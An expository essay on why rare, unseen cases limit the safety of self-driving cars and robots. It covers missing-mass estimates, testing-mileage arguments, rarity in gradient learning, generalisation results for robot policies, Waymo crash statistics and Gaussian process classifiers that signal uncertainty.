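All these figures assume i.i.d. sampling, which is the favourable case, because a changing world keeps adding new kinds. Suppose new kinds take over 0.1 per cent of encounters each year. A robot trained on a million encounters from the 1/k² list starts with a missing mass of 0.07 per cent. After a year the missing mass is about 0.17 per cent, more than half of it from the new kinds.

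### A billion test miles

In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a NASA workshop talk, Koopman (2018) applied similar reasoning to road testing. He estimated that if critical mishaps happen once in 100 million miles, developers need to test for three to ten times that distance. The upper figure, a billion miles, is about 25 round trips on every road in the world. He then considered what such a test would achieve for a vehicle that starts with one unsafe surprise per million miles, if engineers fix every kind of surprise that comes up.

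If surprises occur once per million miles and come in 100 equally likely kinds, each kind occurs about once per 100 million miles. Over a billion miles, each kind appears about ten times, and the chance that at least one kind never appears is below half a per cent. Engineers might then be able to fix them all.

If there are 100,000 kinds of surprise, each occurs once in 100 billion miles. The test still produces about 1,000 surprises, but nearly all are of different kinds, which make up about 1 per cent of the total. Fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to only 1.01 million. Halving the rate of surprises would take about 69 billion miles, or more than 650 years at the two million miles a week that NHTSA estimated for Waymo's fleet in 2025.

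Engineers can't tell from early results which situation they are in. Even with only 100 kinds, the first ten surprises have a 63 per cent chance of all being different. After 1,000 surprises, engineers can use the Good-Turing estimate to tell the two cases apart. If the list has 100,000 kinds, about 990 will have appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next surprise is new is 99 per cent. If it has 100 kinds, almost certainly none will have appeared exactly once, so the estimate will be zero.

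The surprises that vehicles meet on real roads probably include both common and rare kinds. Suppose that half of the danger comes from 100 kinds and the other half from 100,000. A billion miles of testing would then roughly double the distance between surprises, to 2 million miles, after which further testing would achieve very little. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* concludes that a simple "drive/fail/fix" process may never reach acceptable safety. Vehicles would therefore need to detect surprises as they meet them.

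The list of possible faults may be very long because faults, like unusual street scenes, can arise from combinations. The blog post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* describes a hypothetical car with 100 subsystems, any six of which can interact to cause a new problem. It counts 100⁶, or a trillion, places where problems could occur. Counting each set of six different subsystems once gives about 1.2 billion, which is still far too many to fix one at a time. A commenter replied that possible failures can be numerous without being likely.

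That reply also shows a limit of Koopman's example, which assumes one unsafe surprise per million miles without evidence for that rate. If a vehicle started with one per ten billion miles, people might accept the risk without knowing whether it came from 100 kinds of surprise or 100,000. Another commenter suggested that a product becomes worth using once its failure rate drops below some threshold, which testing may be able to reach. Koopman partly agrees in a later article, writing that the safety question has always been about catching enough edge cases to make the remaining risk tolerable, rather than all of them. He doubts that robotaxis are near that point and thinks getting there could easily take a decade, if it is possible at all.

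### Rare examples that a network barely learns from

The discussion so far has assumed that one example of a kind is enough to learn it. Liu and Feng (2024) drop this assumption in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. They argue that the essential difficulty is the rarity of safety-critical events, whether or not the distribution is long-tailed. These events are so rare that, even when the training set includes them, ordinary data swamp whatever a network could learn from them.

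Their argument concerns the way neural networks learn. Training changes a network's parameters in small steps. At each step, the algorithm takes a batch of n examples and calculates, for each example, how a small change in each parameter would affect the objective. This quantity is the gradient, and its average over the batch determines the step. Let Y be the gradient from one example for one parameter, and let the safety-critical examples have a probability of 10^(−r). Liu and Feng compare the usual average with one that replaces the gradient of every ordinary example with zero. They prove that the variance of the usual average is at least 10^r times larger if two conditions hold:

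- Ordinary examples contribute nothing to the gradient on average, so E[Y × I_ordinary] = 0.
- The squared gradient is unrelated to whether an example is rare, so E[Y² × I_rare] = E[Y²] × 10^(−r).

Here E means the average over the training distribution, and each I equals 1 for examples of the named type and 0 for the rest. The zero-contribution condition gives both averages the same expected value, E[Y]. For a single example, the variance of the rare-only version is E[Y² × I_rare] − E[Y]². By the condition on squared gradients, this equals 10^(−r) × E[Y²] − E[Y]², which is at most 10^(−r) × (E[Y²] − E[Y]²), or 10^(−r) times the variance of the usual version.

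Suppose a rare event has a probability of one in a million, so r = 6. Every rare example gives a gradient of +1, while ordinary examples give +1 or −1 at random and cancel out on average. The true average gradient is 0.000001. With a batch of 100 million examples, the usual average has a standard error of 0.0001, which is a hundred times the signal. The rare-only average, which sets ordinary gradients to zero, has a standard error of 0.0000001, a tenth of the signal. The variances differ by a factor of a million, which matches the theorem.

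The rare-only average still depends on having rare examples, and a batch of 100 million contains only about 100. A batch of 10,000 has a 99 per cent chance of containing none, in which case the average is zero and the network learns nothing from it. Discarding ordinary data removes noise but can't replace rare examples that nobody has collected.

According to Liu and Feng, the variance of the usual average grows exponentially with rarity, provided that the rare-only variance doesn't shrink exponentially. In this example the rare-only variance does shrink, and the usual variance stays roughly constant as events become rarer. The effect on the network is still much the same, because an event that is ten times rarer contributes a tenth as much to the average gradient and is harder to distinguish from the noise.

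Neither condition is likely to hold exactly, and Liu and Feng say they chose both mainly to keep the analysis simple. The zero-contribution condition suits one of their projects, in which a network learns to make surrounding vehicles behave dangerously in order to test a self-driving car. That network learns almost nothing from uneventful driving. A pedestrian detector, by contrast, learns mostly from ordinary street scenes, and their average contribution approaches zero only once the detector handles them well.

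The condition on squared gradients becomes less realistic as training goes on. Liu and Feng argue that it holds approximately at the start, when the parameters are random. Later, a detector tends to make its largest errors on rare examples, so those examples have larger gradients. If the rare gradients in the example above were 100 times as large as the ordinary ones, the factor of a million would fall to about 100. For a pedestrian detector, then, this condition fits best at the start of training and the other fits best at the end, so 10^r is a poor guide to the size of the effect.

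Liu and Feng report that in safety-critical perception, common cases often outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one, while existing methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios below a thousand to one. They also note that the problem gets worse as vehicles improve, because safer vehicles produce fewer dangerous events to learn from.

The shape of the distribution still matters. Koopman's two lists have the same overall rate of surprises, but a billion miles of testing nearly eliminates the danger from one and leaves 99 per cent of it in the other. The number of kinds of surprise determines how many of them engineers get to see, and the rarity of each kind affects whether a network learns it from the examples they find.

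Uncertain labels slow learning further. In *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) consider driving data in which several actions would have been acceptable but the recording shows only one. When the kth most common kind of situation has probability proportional to 1/k^b, they give a learning exponent of (b − 1)/2b, half that of Hutter's noise-free learner. With b = 2, a hundredfold increase in data cuts the error only about threefold, compared with tenfold for the noise-free learner. They also note that a system could fail every time it meets a fallen motorcyclist and barely be penalised in training, because the failure counts towards the average loss only in proportion to how often it occurs.

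### Looking for rare cases on purpose

Engineers can search for rare cases instead of waiting to encounter them by chance. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe Meteor, a tool that their company, Mobileye, built for this purpose. An AI agent examines a driving model's failures on its training data and proposes a description of what they have in common, such as a pedestrian whose legs are out of sight. It then searches millions of hours of indexed footage for similar scenes and generates more if there are too few. If the model also does clearly worse than average on these scenes, the agent accepts the description and adds the scenes to the training data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conclude that the long tail is huge but "enumerable" with the right tools.

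Meteor addresses the problem of swamped examples well, since it concentrates training on cases that the model gets wrong. It is less suited to unseen kinds, because its search starts from failures on data that Mobileye already has. The article is Mobileye's account of its own product, and it gives no figures for how much Meteor reduces errors.

Novikov calculates how to divide a training budget when the kinds of case and their frequencies are already known. In one example, four kinds make up 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent of what a system will meet, and one example is enough to learn a kind. With only five training examples, the best plan is to leave out the rarest kind. With 20, it is better to give each kind between 20 and 29 per cent of the examples. This covers an expected 99.8 per cent of future encounters, compared with 97.6 per cent if the examples match the real frequencies. A large training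 set should therefore contain a higher proportion of rare cases than the system will meet. But the calculation weights kinds only by frequency, so with a small budget it would leave out a rare kind even if that kind kills people.

Koopman warns that retraining may not fix even a known problem. He cites a *Wired* report that a school district tried without success to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that bad behavior is harder to correct in systems trained end to end, from sensor data to driving decisions.

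### What counts as a kind

These calculations all require somebody to sort encounters into kinds, and there are many ways to do it. Two camera images almost never match pixel for pixel, so if every distinct image is its own kind, all 10,000 encounters in the robot's log appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is then 100 per cent, and it stays at about that level however many images engineers add. If the only kinds are "object" and "clear", the missing mass drops to zero as soon as the log contains one of each. Splitting kinds more finely can raise the missing mass but never lower it, so a figure such as 1.2 per cent means little without the list of kinds used to calculate it.

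The same objection applies to Koopman's 100,000 kinds of surprise, which might fall into 100 families of 1,000 similar cases each. Counting surprises on the road cannot show whether fixing one case fixes its whole family. If it does, a billion miles of testing is enough, but if every case needs its own fix, the testing achieves almost nothing.

The missing mass can be defined by distance instead of by a list of kinds. In *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces*, Maurer (2022) defines it as the probability that a new case lies further than some distance r from every case in the sample. One of his examples is the chance that lightning will strike more than a given distance from all previously observed strikes. The Good-Turing estimate then becomes the share of sample points that lie further than r from every other point. For 10,000 points, Maurer's general bound on the estimate's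 typical error is about 2.6 percentage points, and the error may be much smaller in practice.

This replaces the choice of kinds with a choice of r and of how to measure distance. If r is close to zero, almost every image is new, and if it is large enough, none is. Maurer also shows that the missing mass can vary wildly between samples when the data have many dimensions. In his example, nearly all points lie on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere, far from one another, and a few lie at its centre. Because r is slightly larger than the sphere's radius, a sample with even one central point covers the whole distribution, while a sample without one leaves nearly all of it uncovered. With the right proportion of central points, each outcome has a probability of one half. An engineer can still estimate the missing mass of the sample in hand, but another sample of the same size may have a very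 different missing mass.

Koopman prefers to define an edge case as anything under-represented in the training data, however common it is on the road, but this doesn't settle the grouping either. He holds that, equipment faults aside, a self-driving vehicle that makes a mistake has by definition met an edge case. Under this definition, companies can't excuse failures on common objects as bad luck. But it also means no mistake could count as evidence against the claim that edge cases cause mistakes.

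For premises 2 and 3, the most useful grouping puts two cases in the same kind if a classifier that learns one can also handle the other. Meteor's check on similar scenes partly tests this, since it shows whether a failure extends beyond the case that revealed it. Under this grouping, the kinds depend on the classifier as well as the street. A classifier that needs a separate example of a loose horse for every coat colour and every kind of weather will have a much larger missing mass than one that needs only one horse.

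## Whether better generalisation makes unseen cases harmless

Grimmett and colleagues' argument has two more premises: a classifier is more likely to be wrong about cases unlike its training data, and some of those errors are very costly. Without them the missing mass would hardly matter, because a kind of case missing from the training set does no harm if the classifier handles it correctly anyway. As a rough formula,

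expected harm from unseen cases = M × e × h

where M is the missing mass, e is the share of unseen cases that the robot gets wrong, and h is the average harm per error. Cutting e from 50 per cent to 5 per cent does as much good as cutting M tenfold, which took a hundredfold increase in data when the kinds followed the 1/k² list. Better generalisation could therefore be a much cheaper remedy than more examples.

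### The case for scale

A model can handle a case it has never seen if the case consists of familiar parts. The 10,000 combinations of carried object, posture and lighting in the earlier example are made from only 80 separate parts. Suppose that every combination is equally likely and the training set contains 500 scenes. About 95 per cent of new scenes will then be combinations missing from the training set, but only about 0.004 per cent will include an object, posture or kind of lighting that is missing from it. This particular tail therefore poses very little risk to a model that learns the parts and can recombine them.

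People seem to do something similar. Liu and Feng note that a human learner typically needs less than a hundred hours of driving practice, and they list better generalisation among the possible remedies for the curse of rarity. A new driver already knows a lot about horses, children and floods. Engineers try to give robots a similar head start through pretraining, in which a network learns first from a very large and varied collection, such as web images or videos of people at work, and then from data about its own job.

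Most of the recent evidence concerns robot policies, which are networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. In April 2025 the US start-up Physical Intelligence reported that its π0.5 policy could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though not always on the first try. The company's *π0.7* (2026) described a policy that also carried out tasks absent from its training data, including using unfamiliar kitchen appliances and folding laundry with a robot for which the company had no laundry-folding data. The company calls these results the first signs of compositional generalisation, which means recombining skills learned in different tasks.

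Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, says in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain* that once a model starts to recombine skills, its capabilities rise "more than linearly" with the amount of data. If he is right, the slow decline of the missing mass is a poor guide to how fast errors decline, because the missing-mass calculation assumes that learning one kind of case doesn't help with any other.

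### Robots in homes they have not seen

Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 rented homes around San Francisco in September 2026. The robots had to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a Chinese news report, a tidying trial succeeded only if all 13 to 15 toys ended up in the basket, and any safety intervention by a person counted as a failure. Figure collected no data in the homes beforehand and checked that the toys, towels and bedding did not appear in its training data for the three chores.

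The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56 per cent, according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). A second model with the same design and chore data, but no pretraining on Index, Figure's large collection of recorded human behaviour, succeeded in 9 per cent. Since pretraining was the only difference, this is strong evidence that broad data helps in unfamiliar places. 爱范儿 also reports that Helix 2.5 matched the success rate of its predecessor at a single site where Figure had collected data first.

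The homes and objects were new, but Figure had already trained the model on all three chores elsewhere. 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that others in the industry deny that the model generalises at all. That is hard to reconcile with the rise from 9 to 56 per cent, but how unfamiliar the tests were is open to question. No tested task made up more than 1.9 per cent of Index, but that share can still be many hours of recordings. 腾讯科技 reports that Index grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second, and at that rate 1.9 per cent of a single day's recordings is about 960 hours.

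Success also depends heavily on what has changed. In *WLA³* (2026), a policy succeeded 81.9 per cent of the time on six real-robot tasks with new object placements, lighting and backgrounds. New objects, scenes and tasks are much harder. *Ego4WAM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a two-armed robot on 300 demonstrations of putting objects into a basket, then changed either the objects or the surroundings. *LocoManiLab* (2026) compared policies for humanoid robots that walk and handle objects. *OpenRUA* (2026) used 16 multi-step tasks absent from a policy's training data.

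| Test | Success on familiar cases | Success on new cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sun and colleagues, new objects | 60% | 10% |
| Sun and colleagues, new scenes | 60% | 0% |
| *LocoManiLab*, best policy on new tasks | 80.2% | 25.2% |
| *OpenRUA*, learned policy | 42.1% (the same 16 tasks, after training on them) | 0.2% |
| *OpenRUA*, coding agent | 26.3% | 28.1% |

The robots and tasks differ too much for comparisons between rows, but the first four rows all support the premise that models make more errors on what they have not seen. The last row is an exception, because the coding agent did no worse on the new tasks. This agent is a general-purpose AI model that writes a control program during each attempt, without any learned robot policy. It failed more than 70 per cent of the time on both sets of tasks, so its failures seem to come from the tasks' difficulty rather than their novelty.

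The RoboDojo robot benchmark, whose leaderboard Sun and colleagues reproduce, shows a similar split. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra succeeds on 30.5 per cent of the tasks that test generalisation, against 17 per cent for the best specialised robot policy listed. On tasks that require precise movement, it succeeds on 4 per cent, while Sun and colleagues' own policy reaches 22 per cent. Broad training can evidently reduce the errors caused by unfamiliar inputs but leave many other errors, which an out-of-distribution detector would do little to prevent.

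### More hours or more kinds of task

Sun and colleagues also asked which kind of extra data helps. They used first-person videos of people working with their hands, and a model that learns to predict both the next camera images and the right actions. In one series of experiments, they kept to the 500 most common tasks and increased the video from 1,000 to 4,000 hours. In another, they increased the number of tasks from 500 to 6,000 and kept the average time per task about the same, so the total rose from 1,000 to 12,000 hours.

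Success on RoboDojo's generalisation tasks rose from 5.0 to 7.8 per cent with more hours and from 5.0 to 7.0 per cent with more tasks. On long, multi-step tasks, it rose from 12.0 to 16.2 per cent in both cases. Adding tasks took three times as much video as adding hours, gained no more, and reduced success on the precision tasks. Sun and colleagues advise covering common behaviour thoroughly before moving far into rare behaviour.

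Differences of a percentage point at such low success rates are weak evidence for a general rule. Still, some tasks improved and others got worse as the mixture widened, whereas the missing-mass calculations assume that learning one kind of case never harms performance on another. Novikov's advice to over-represent rare cases in a large training set depends on the same assumption.

Broad data had a clearer benefit when robot data was scarce. With only 20 robot demonstrations of folding a cloth, plus 500 by people, the policy did not work. With a further stage of training on many unrelated human tasks, the same demonstrations were enough for 80 per cent success in familiar conditions, 80 per cent with new objects and 60 per cent in new scenes. These round percentages probably each come from a small number of trials. The human demonstrations included the new objects and scenes, so they were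 new only to the robot. The policy transferred what it had learned from human hands to a gripper, which is useful but does not show that it can cope with something nobody had recorded.

### Rare tasks that are already in the training set

When a training set contains only a few examples of a rare task, the obvious remedy is to show them to the network more often. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Beyond the Majority* on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, with 46 demonstrations of the most common task and five of the rarest. They sampled each task with probability proportional to n^q, where n is its number of demonstrations. At q = 1, the original distribution, the most common task is sampled 9.2 times as often as the rarest. At q = 0.25, it is sampled only 1.7 times as often.

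Re-sampling made almost no difference. Average success was 26.5 per cent without it and between 25.1 and 27.1 per cent with it. There were too few different rare examples, and repeating five demonstrations adds no new positions or angles. The common examples hardly overwhelmed the rare ones, since the imbalance here is tiny compared with the million-to-one ratios that worry Liu and Feng.

Zhu and colleagues then compared this policy with one trained on a balanced set of 38 to 47 demonstrations per task. On the seven rarer tasks, the risk of failing while the arm reached for the object was about four times as high as with balanced data, while the risk of failing later was only 1.6 times as high. They therefore took recordings of the arm approaching common objects and replaced those objects with ones from the rare tasks. This raised average success to 36.1 per cent in simulation, and from 39.1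 to 54.1 per cent on six real-robot tasks. The skill learned on common objects transferred to rare ones only after the researchers had worked out what to transfer and built the examples.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Counterfactual Learning for Long-Tailed Robotic Policies*, examined what a policy does when it fails at a rare task. They placed one object on each side of a container and supplied up to 20 times as many demonstrations for one object as for the other. The greater the imbalance, the more often the arm moved towards the common object when its instruction named the rare one. Hiding the relevant part of the image strengthened this tendency, and swapping the roles of the two objects reversed it. A policy that lacks evidence about a rare case may therefore carry out the common action fluently in the wrong place rather than hesitate, which is the kind of error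 that Grimmett and colleagues fear most.

Their remedy makes the policy's actions depend more on the relevant part of the image. During training, the method hides the tenth of the image patches most relevant to both the instruction and the action, and computes a second prediction without them. It then subtracts 0.3 times this second prediction from the normal one and trains the result to match the demonstrated action. The weight of this extra training rises from zero for the most common task to one for the rarest.

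Chen and colleagues tested it on a single instruction, putting a green block into a box, with different objects nearby. The training set had 50 demonstrations for the most common arrangement and five for the rarest. Average success rose from 34.7 to 37.6 per cent in simulation and from 28.5 to 34.3 per cent on a real robot. On Zhu and colleagues' ten tasks, the average rose from 40.8 to 53.0 per cent, but success on the rarest task, putting a wine bottle on a rack, rose only from 0 to 2.4 per cent. Ordinary training on the balanced set, which had 38 demonstrations of that task, reached 26.2 per cent on it.

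These percentages should be treated with some caution, because the two groups started from 26.5 and 40.8 per cent despite reporting that they used the same model and the same unbalanced training set. That gap is larger than the improvement either method achieved on the ten tasks.

### Getting rare cases on purpose

If real examples help more than clever training, it makes sense to collect them. A fleet records far more driving than people can label, so engineers use filters to choose which recordings to keep. Liu and Feng describe a filter that Tesla has proposed, called shadow mode. While a person drives, the driving software works out what it would do, and the system selects moments when the software's choice differs from the driver's.

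Shadow mode can find a loose horse even if nobody anticipated one. But it relies on someone's decision to treat disagreement between driver and software as a sign of an interesting case, so it misses any danger to which both respond in the same way. If both pass a parked van at the same speed and neither notices the child behind it, the log looks ordinary. A filter that searches for recordings matching a description, as Mobileye's Meteor does, needs a person or an AI system to write the description first. Choosing recordings by the model's own uncertainty requires no description, but it works only if the model is uncertain about the cases it would get wrong.

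Simulation can supply cases that no vehicle has recorded. One way to build a simulator is to train a world model, a network that predicts the next camera images from the previous ones and the vehicle's actions. An engineer can add a horse to a recording of an empty road and let the driving software react while the world model generates each new image. The engineer can create thousands of variations of this scene, though the horse will move only as realistically as the world model has learned to make it. If the engineer doesn't specify a rare event, a world model that reproduces its training data faithfully will generate it only about as often as a vehicle would encounter it on the road.

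An algorithm can also alter the simulated traffic until the software fails. It may find failures that no engineer imagined, but only among the alterations that engineers allowed. If it can only move cars and pedestrians, for example, it will not reveal that the software fails on floodwater. Liu and Feng add that many methods for generating dangerous scenarios are limited to short segments with few moving objects.

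General-purpose AI models may widen the search considerably, because their training data covers much of the web and describes more strange events than any engineering team has seen. But they are still unlikely to propose a scooter design that first goes on sale next year. Mining and simulation can make e small for every kind of case that a person or model has proposed, but they leave out the kinds that neither has.

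### What crash rates say about driverless fleets

Waymo's fleet has now driven far enough to provide some evidence on whether the remaining errors matter. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Over about 50 million autonomous miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. The results vary somewhat between cities, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identifies Austin as the exception.

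Waymo published newer figures in September 2026, covering 271 million driverless miles. Its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 per cent, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Such comparisons multiply the human crash rate by the fleet's mileage to get an expected number of crashes, then subtract the actual number. These figures imply that human drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes over that distance and that Waymo's cars had about 185.

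The result depends on which human drivers serve as the benchmark. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman lists what a fair comparison has to allow for, including location, weather, road type, vehicle age and who is driving. Comparing new cars on good roads with a population that includes drunk drivers and 20-year-old cars would be misleading. He accepts that the industry has made some progress towards fairer comparisons. But the benchmark would have to be badly wrong to account for an 82 per cent reduction. If the true human rate were only half the one Waymo used, its cars would still have had 64 per cent fewer injury crashes.

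Deaths are harder to assess because they are much rarer. If human drivers cause one fatal crash per 100 million miles, an equally dangerous fleet would still have about a 7 per cent chance of driving 271 million miles without one.

### Eliminated, tolerable or recognised

People arguing about the long tail often conflate three claims. The first is that better models have eliminated the tail, so that M × e is practically zero. The second is that M × e × h is low enough for people to accept. The third is that the robot recognises tail cases and so raises an alarm in most of those it would otherwise get wrong.

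Crash rates are good evidence that the tail of unseen cases is tolerable on average, but they cannot show that it is gone. About 185 injury crashes remain, and although some may have been entirely other people's fault, the 2026 recalls describe mistakes that were clearly the software's. A household robot's success rate also cannot show whether unseen cases are harmless for cars, or vice versa, because their failures have different consequences. Helix 2.5 failed in 44 per cent of its trials, a rate that would be unacceptable for a car but matters little when the failure is a badly folded towel.

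Koopman mainly objects to the word "average". He imagines a country where driverless cars cut annual road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children on school crossings, hit by speeding cars that have run red lights. He expects the public to reject this despite the 30,000 lives saved. The example is deliberately extreme, and it concerns what people will accept more than how much harm is done, but a milder version could easily go unnoticed. Suppose that 20 of Waymo's 185 injury crashes were of a kind that human drivers would have caused only twice over the same distance. The cars would have caused ten times as many crashes of that kind as people, and the overall reduction would still be 82 per cent.

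Koopman calls such patterns risk hot spots. He would judge a fleet against several separate limits, so that a low crash rate could not make up for repeatedly breaking traffic rules or for shifting risk onto pedestrians. On that last point, Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* that the Waymo fleet's advantage over human drivers is larger for crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists. Identifying hot spots requires statistical care, because sorting 185 crashes in enough different ways will produce a group that looks bad by chance.

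The objection is much stronger for repeated failures that have not yet hurt anybody. Waymo's cars have driven into closed freeway lanes, by the company's account without hurting anybody, and such failures don't raise its injury-crash rate however often they recur. The same is true of driving past a stopped school bus without hitting a child. Average rates also reflect the software that was running when the miles were driven, and Koopman points out that any update can make them a worse guide to the future. Waymo's August 2025 release made past rates a worse guide to how its cars would behave around school buses.

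These figures don't measure whether the cars recognise unfamiliar situations. A mile without a crash counts the same whether the car braked for a pedestrian it had correctly identified, slowed down because it could not identify an object, or completely misread the scene without crashing. Testing the claim about recognition requires a record of how uncertain the model was at each moment and whether it was right. A robot that fails constantly could do better on that test than a fleet with an excellent safety record, if the robot always detects when a situation is beyond its abilities.

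## Classifiers that average over many models

A robot can slow down for an unfamiliar object only if its software detects that the object is unfamiliar. The simplest signal to use is the probability that the classifier already returns. In *Knowing When We Don't Know* (2013), Grimmett, Paul and colleagues at the University of Oxford proposed judging robot classifiers by how well this probability reflects their limits, a quality they called introspection. An introspective classifier is confident when it is right and uncertain when it makes a mistake. They argued that a classifier comes closer to this if it averages the answers of all the models that fit its training data, instead of relying on the single best one. The group's longer 2016 study tested the idea on more classifiers and data, and a later corrigendum withdrew part of the study's conclusion.

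### Two kinds of uncertainty

A classifier may be uncertain about an image for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the image itself, such as a grey shape at dusk that could be a bin or a crouching person, and more training data would not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty, mentioned earlier, comes from gaps in the training data. A classifier trained without images of horses has little basis for classifying even a sharp photograph of one, and adding such images to the training set would reduce this uncertainty.

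Grimmett and colleagues measure the two together as normalised entropy. For c classes with probabilities p₁ to p_c,

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log_c pᵢ

Using the number of classes as the base of the logarithm keeps H between 0 (certain) and 1 (all classes equally likely). With two classes, a probability of 0.5 gives an H of 1, 0.9 gives 0.47 and 0.99 gives 0.08. A simpler measure is 1 minus the gap between the two highest probabilities. With three classes, it gives the maximum uncertainty of 1 for the probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0, even though the classifier gives the third class no probability. Normalised entropy is 0.63 in that case, because it takes every class into account.

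Now suppose that ten models fit the training data equally well. If all ten give an image a probability of 0.5, the uncertainty is aleatoric. If five give 0.99 and five give 0.01, each model is nearly certain and the uncertainty comes from the disagreement between them, so it is epistemic. The average probability is 0.5 and H is 1 in both cases, but H splits into two parts:

entropy of the average = average entropy of the models + disagreement between the models

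The parts are 1 and 0 in the first case and 0.08 and 0.92 in the second. A vehicle choosing between "stop" and "go" needs only the average. The split matters more to an engineer choosing images for a person to label, since labelling more grey shapes at dusk would achieve little. Triebel, Grimmett and colleagues (2013) explored using introspective classifiers to choose images for labelling.

If a classifier keeps only one model, the disagreement term is always zero. Its probability can reflect ambiguity between the classes it has learned, but not disagreement with other models that fit the training data equally well.

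### One boundary or many

Two classifiers that roboticists commonly used at the time, the support vector machine (SVM) and LogitBoost, keep only one model. An SVM places its boundary so as to leave the widest possible margin between the two classes. For a new input x*, it returns a score whose sign gives the class:

f(x*) = Σᵢ αᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x*) + w₀

Here yᵢ is the label of training example i (+1 or −1), k is a kernel that measures how similar two inputs are, and training sets the weights αᵢ and the constant w₀. To get a probability, engineers usually apply Platt's method, which passes the score f through an S-shaped curve, p = 1/(1 + exp(A f + B)), and fits A and B to held-out images. LogitBoost adds up the outputs of many simple classifiers (500 in the 2016 study) and applies the same curve with A fixed at −2 and B at 0.

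A small example shows how a single boundary can go wrong. Suppose that each image has two features. The first is 1 in every training image of a clear path and −1 in every training image of an object. The second is 0 in all of them. A linear model gives each image the score

f = w₁ × first feature + w₂ × second feature

and a positive score means "clear". Say that training sets w₁ at 3. It can't determine w₂, because every training image multiplies w₂ by zero, so any value fits equally well. The boundary with the widest margin has w₂ = 0.

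Now the camera captures an image with features 1 and 5. The single boundary's score does not depend on the second feature, so the image scores 3, which the sigmoid σ(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)) converts to a probability of 0.95 that the path is clear. Every training image of a clear path gets the same probability, although none of them resembled this one.

The alternative is to keep every value of w₂ and weight each by its plausibility, for example with a normal distribution of mean 0 and variance 1. The score of the strange image is then 3 + 5w₂, which has a mean of 3 and a variance of 25. The path is almost certainly clear if w₂ is 1, which gives a score of 8, but the probability of a clear path is only 0.12 if w₂ is −1, which gives a score of −2. There is about a 27 per cent chance that w₂ puts the image on the "object" side of the boundary. Averaged over all values of w₂, the probability of a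 clear path is about 0.71, and the normalised entropy rises from 0.28 to 0.86. For an ordinary training image the second feature is 0, so every value of w₂ gives the same score and averaging changes nothing.

This average has no exact formula, but MacKay, in *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*, proposed a simple approximation, which he described as moderating the classifier's output. The approximation divides the mean score by √(1 + πs²/8), where s² is the variance, and then applies the sigmoid. In this case the divisor is 3.29, so the score shrinks from 3 to 0.91, and σ(0.91) is 0.71.

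When the spread of scores is symmetrical, as here, averaging moves the probability towards 0.5 but never across it. At a threshold of 0.5, the averaged classifier therefore assigns the same labels as the classifier with a single boundary, and has the same precision and recall.

A non-linear SVM fails differently. Its usual kernel falls to zero as two inputs move apart, so the sum in its score vanishes for inputs far from all the training data, leaving only the constant w₀. Platt's formula then gives every distant input the same probability, which may not be close to 0.5.

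### Gaussian process classification step by step

In the two-feature example, every candidate boundary was a straight line. Gaussian process classification averages over a much wider family of functions. Williams and Barber (1998), in *Bayesian Classification With Gaussian Processes*, describe an early version, and Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, give a textbook treatment. The method assumes that every possible input has a hidden score, called the latent score, and that the sigmoid of this score is the probability of the first class. Nobody observes the scores themselves, only the labels. The method has four steps:

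1. Choose a kernel k(x, x′). Before any labels are known, the latent scores of any set of inputs have a joint normal distribution, and the kernel gives the covariance between each pair. A high value means that the two scores are probably close.
2. Use Bayes' rule to update this distribution with the training labels. If f stands for the latent scores of the training inputs X and Y for their labels, then p(f | X, Y) = p(Y | f) p(f | X) / p(Y | X).
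3. Work out what the updated scores imply for the latent score f* of a new input x*. The result is a whole distribution for f*, with a mean and a variance.
4. Average the sigmoid over that distribution: p(class 1 | x*) = ∫ σ(f*) p(f* | X, Y, x*) df*.

The sigmoid makes the exact calculation impossible, so in practice a normal distribution stands in for the updated one in step 2. The Laplace approximation centres this normal distribution on the most probable scores. Expectation propagation, which the Oxford group used, refines it by going through the training examples one at a time. Bortolussi, in *Computational Statistics Gaussian Processes*, describes it as the more accurate of the two, but the Laplace formulas are easier to read:

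mean of f* = Σᵢ k(xᵢ, x*) (tᵢ − πᵢ)

variance of f* = k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ (K + W⁻¹)⁻¹ k*

In the first formula, tᵢ is 1 or 0 according to the label of example i, and πᵢ is the probability of class 1 at that example's most probable latent score. Each training example shifts the mean towards its own class, and the shift is larger when the example is more similar to the new input x* and when the model gives the example's label a lower probability. In the second formula, K holds the kernel values between all pairs of training examples, k* holds those between the training examples and x*, and W is a diagonal matrix with entries πᵢ(1 − πᵢ). The training examples reduce the variance from its value before training, k(x*, x*), and the reduction is larger when they are more similar to x*.

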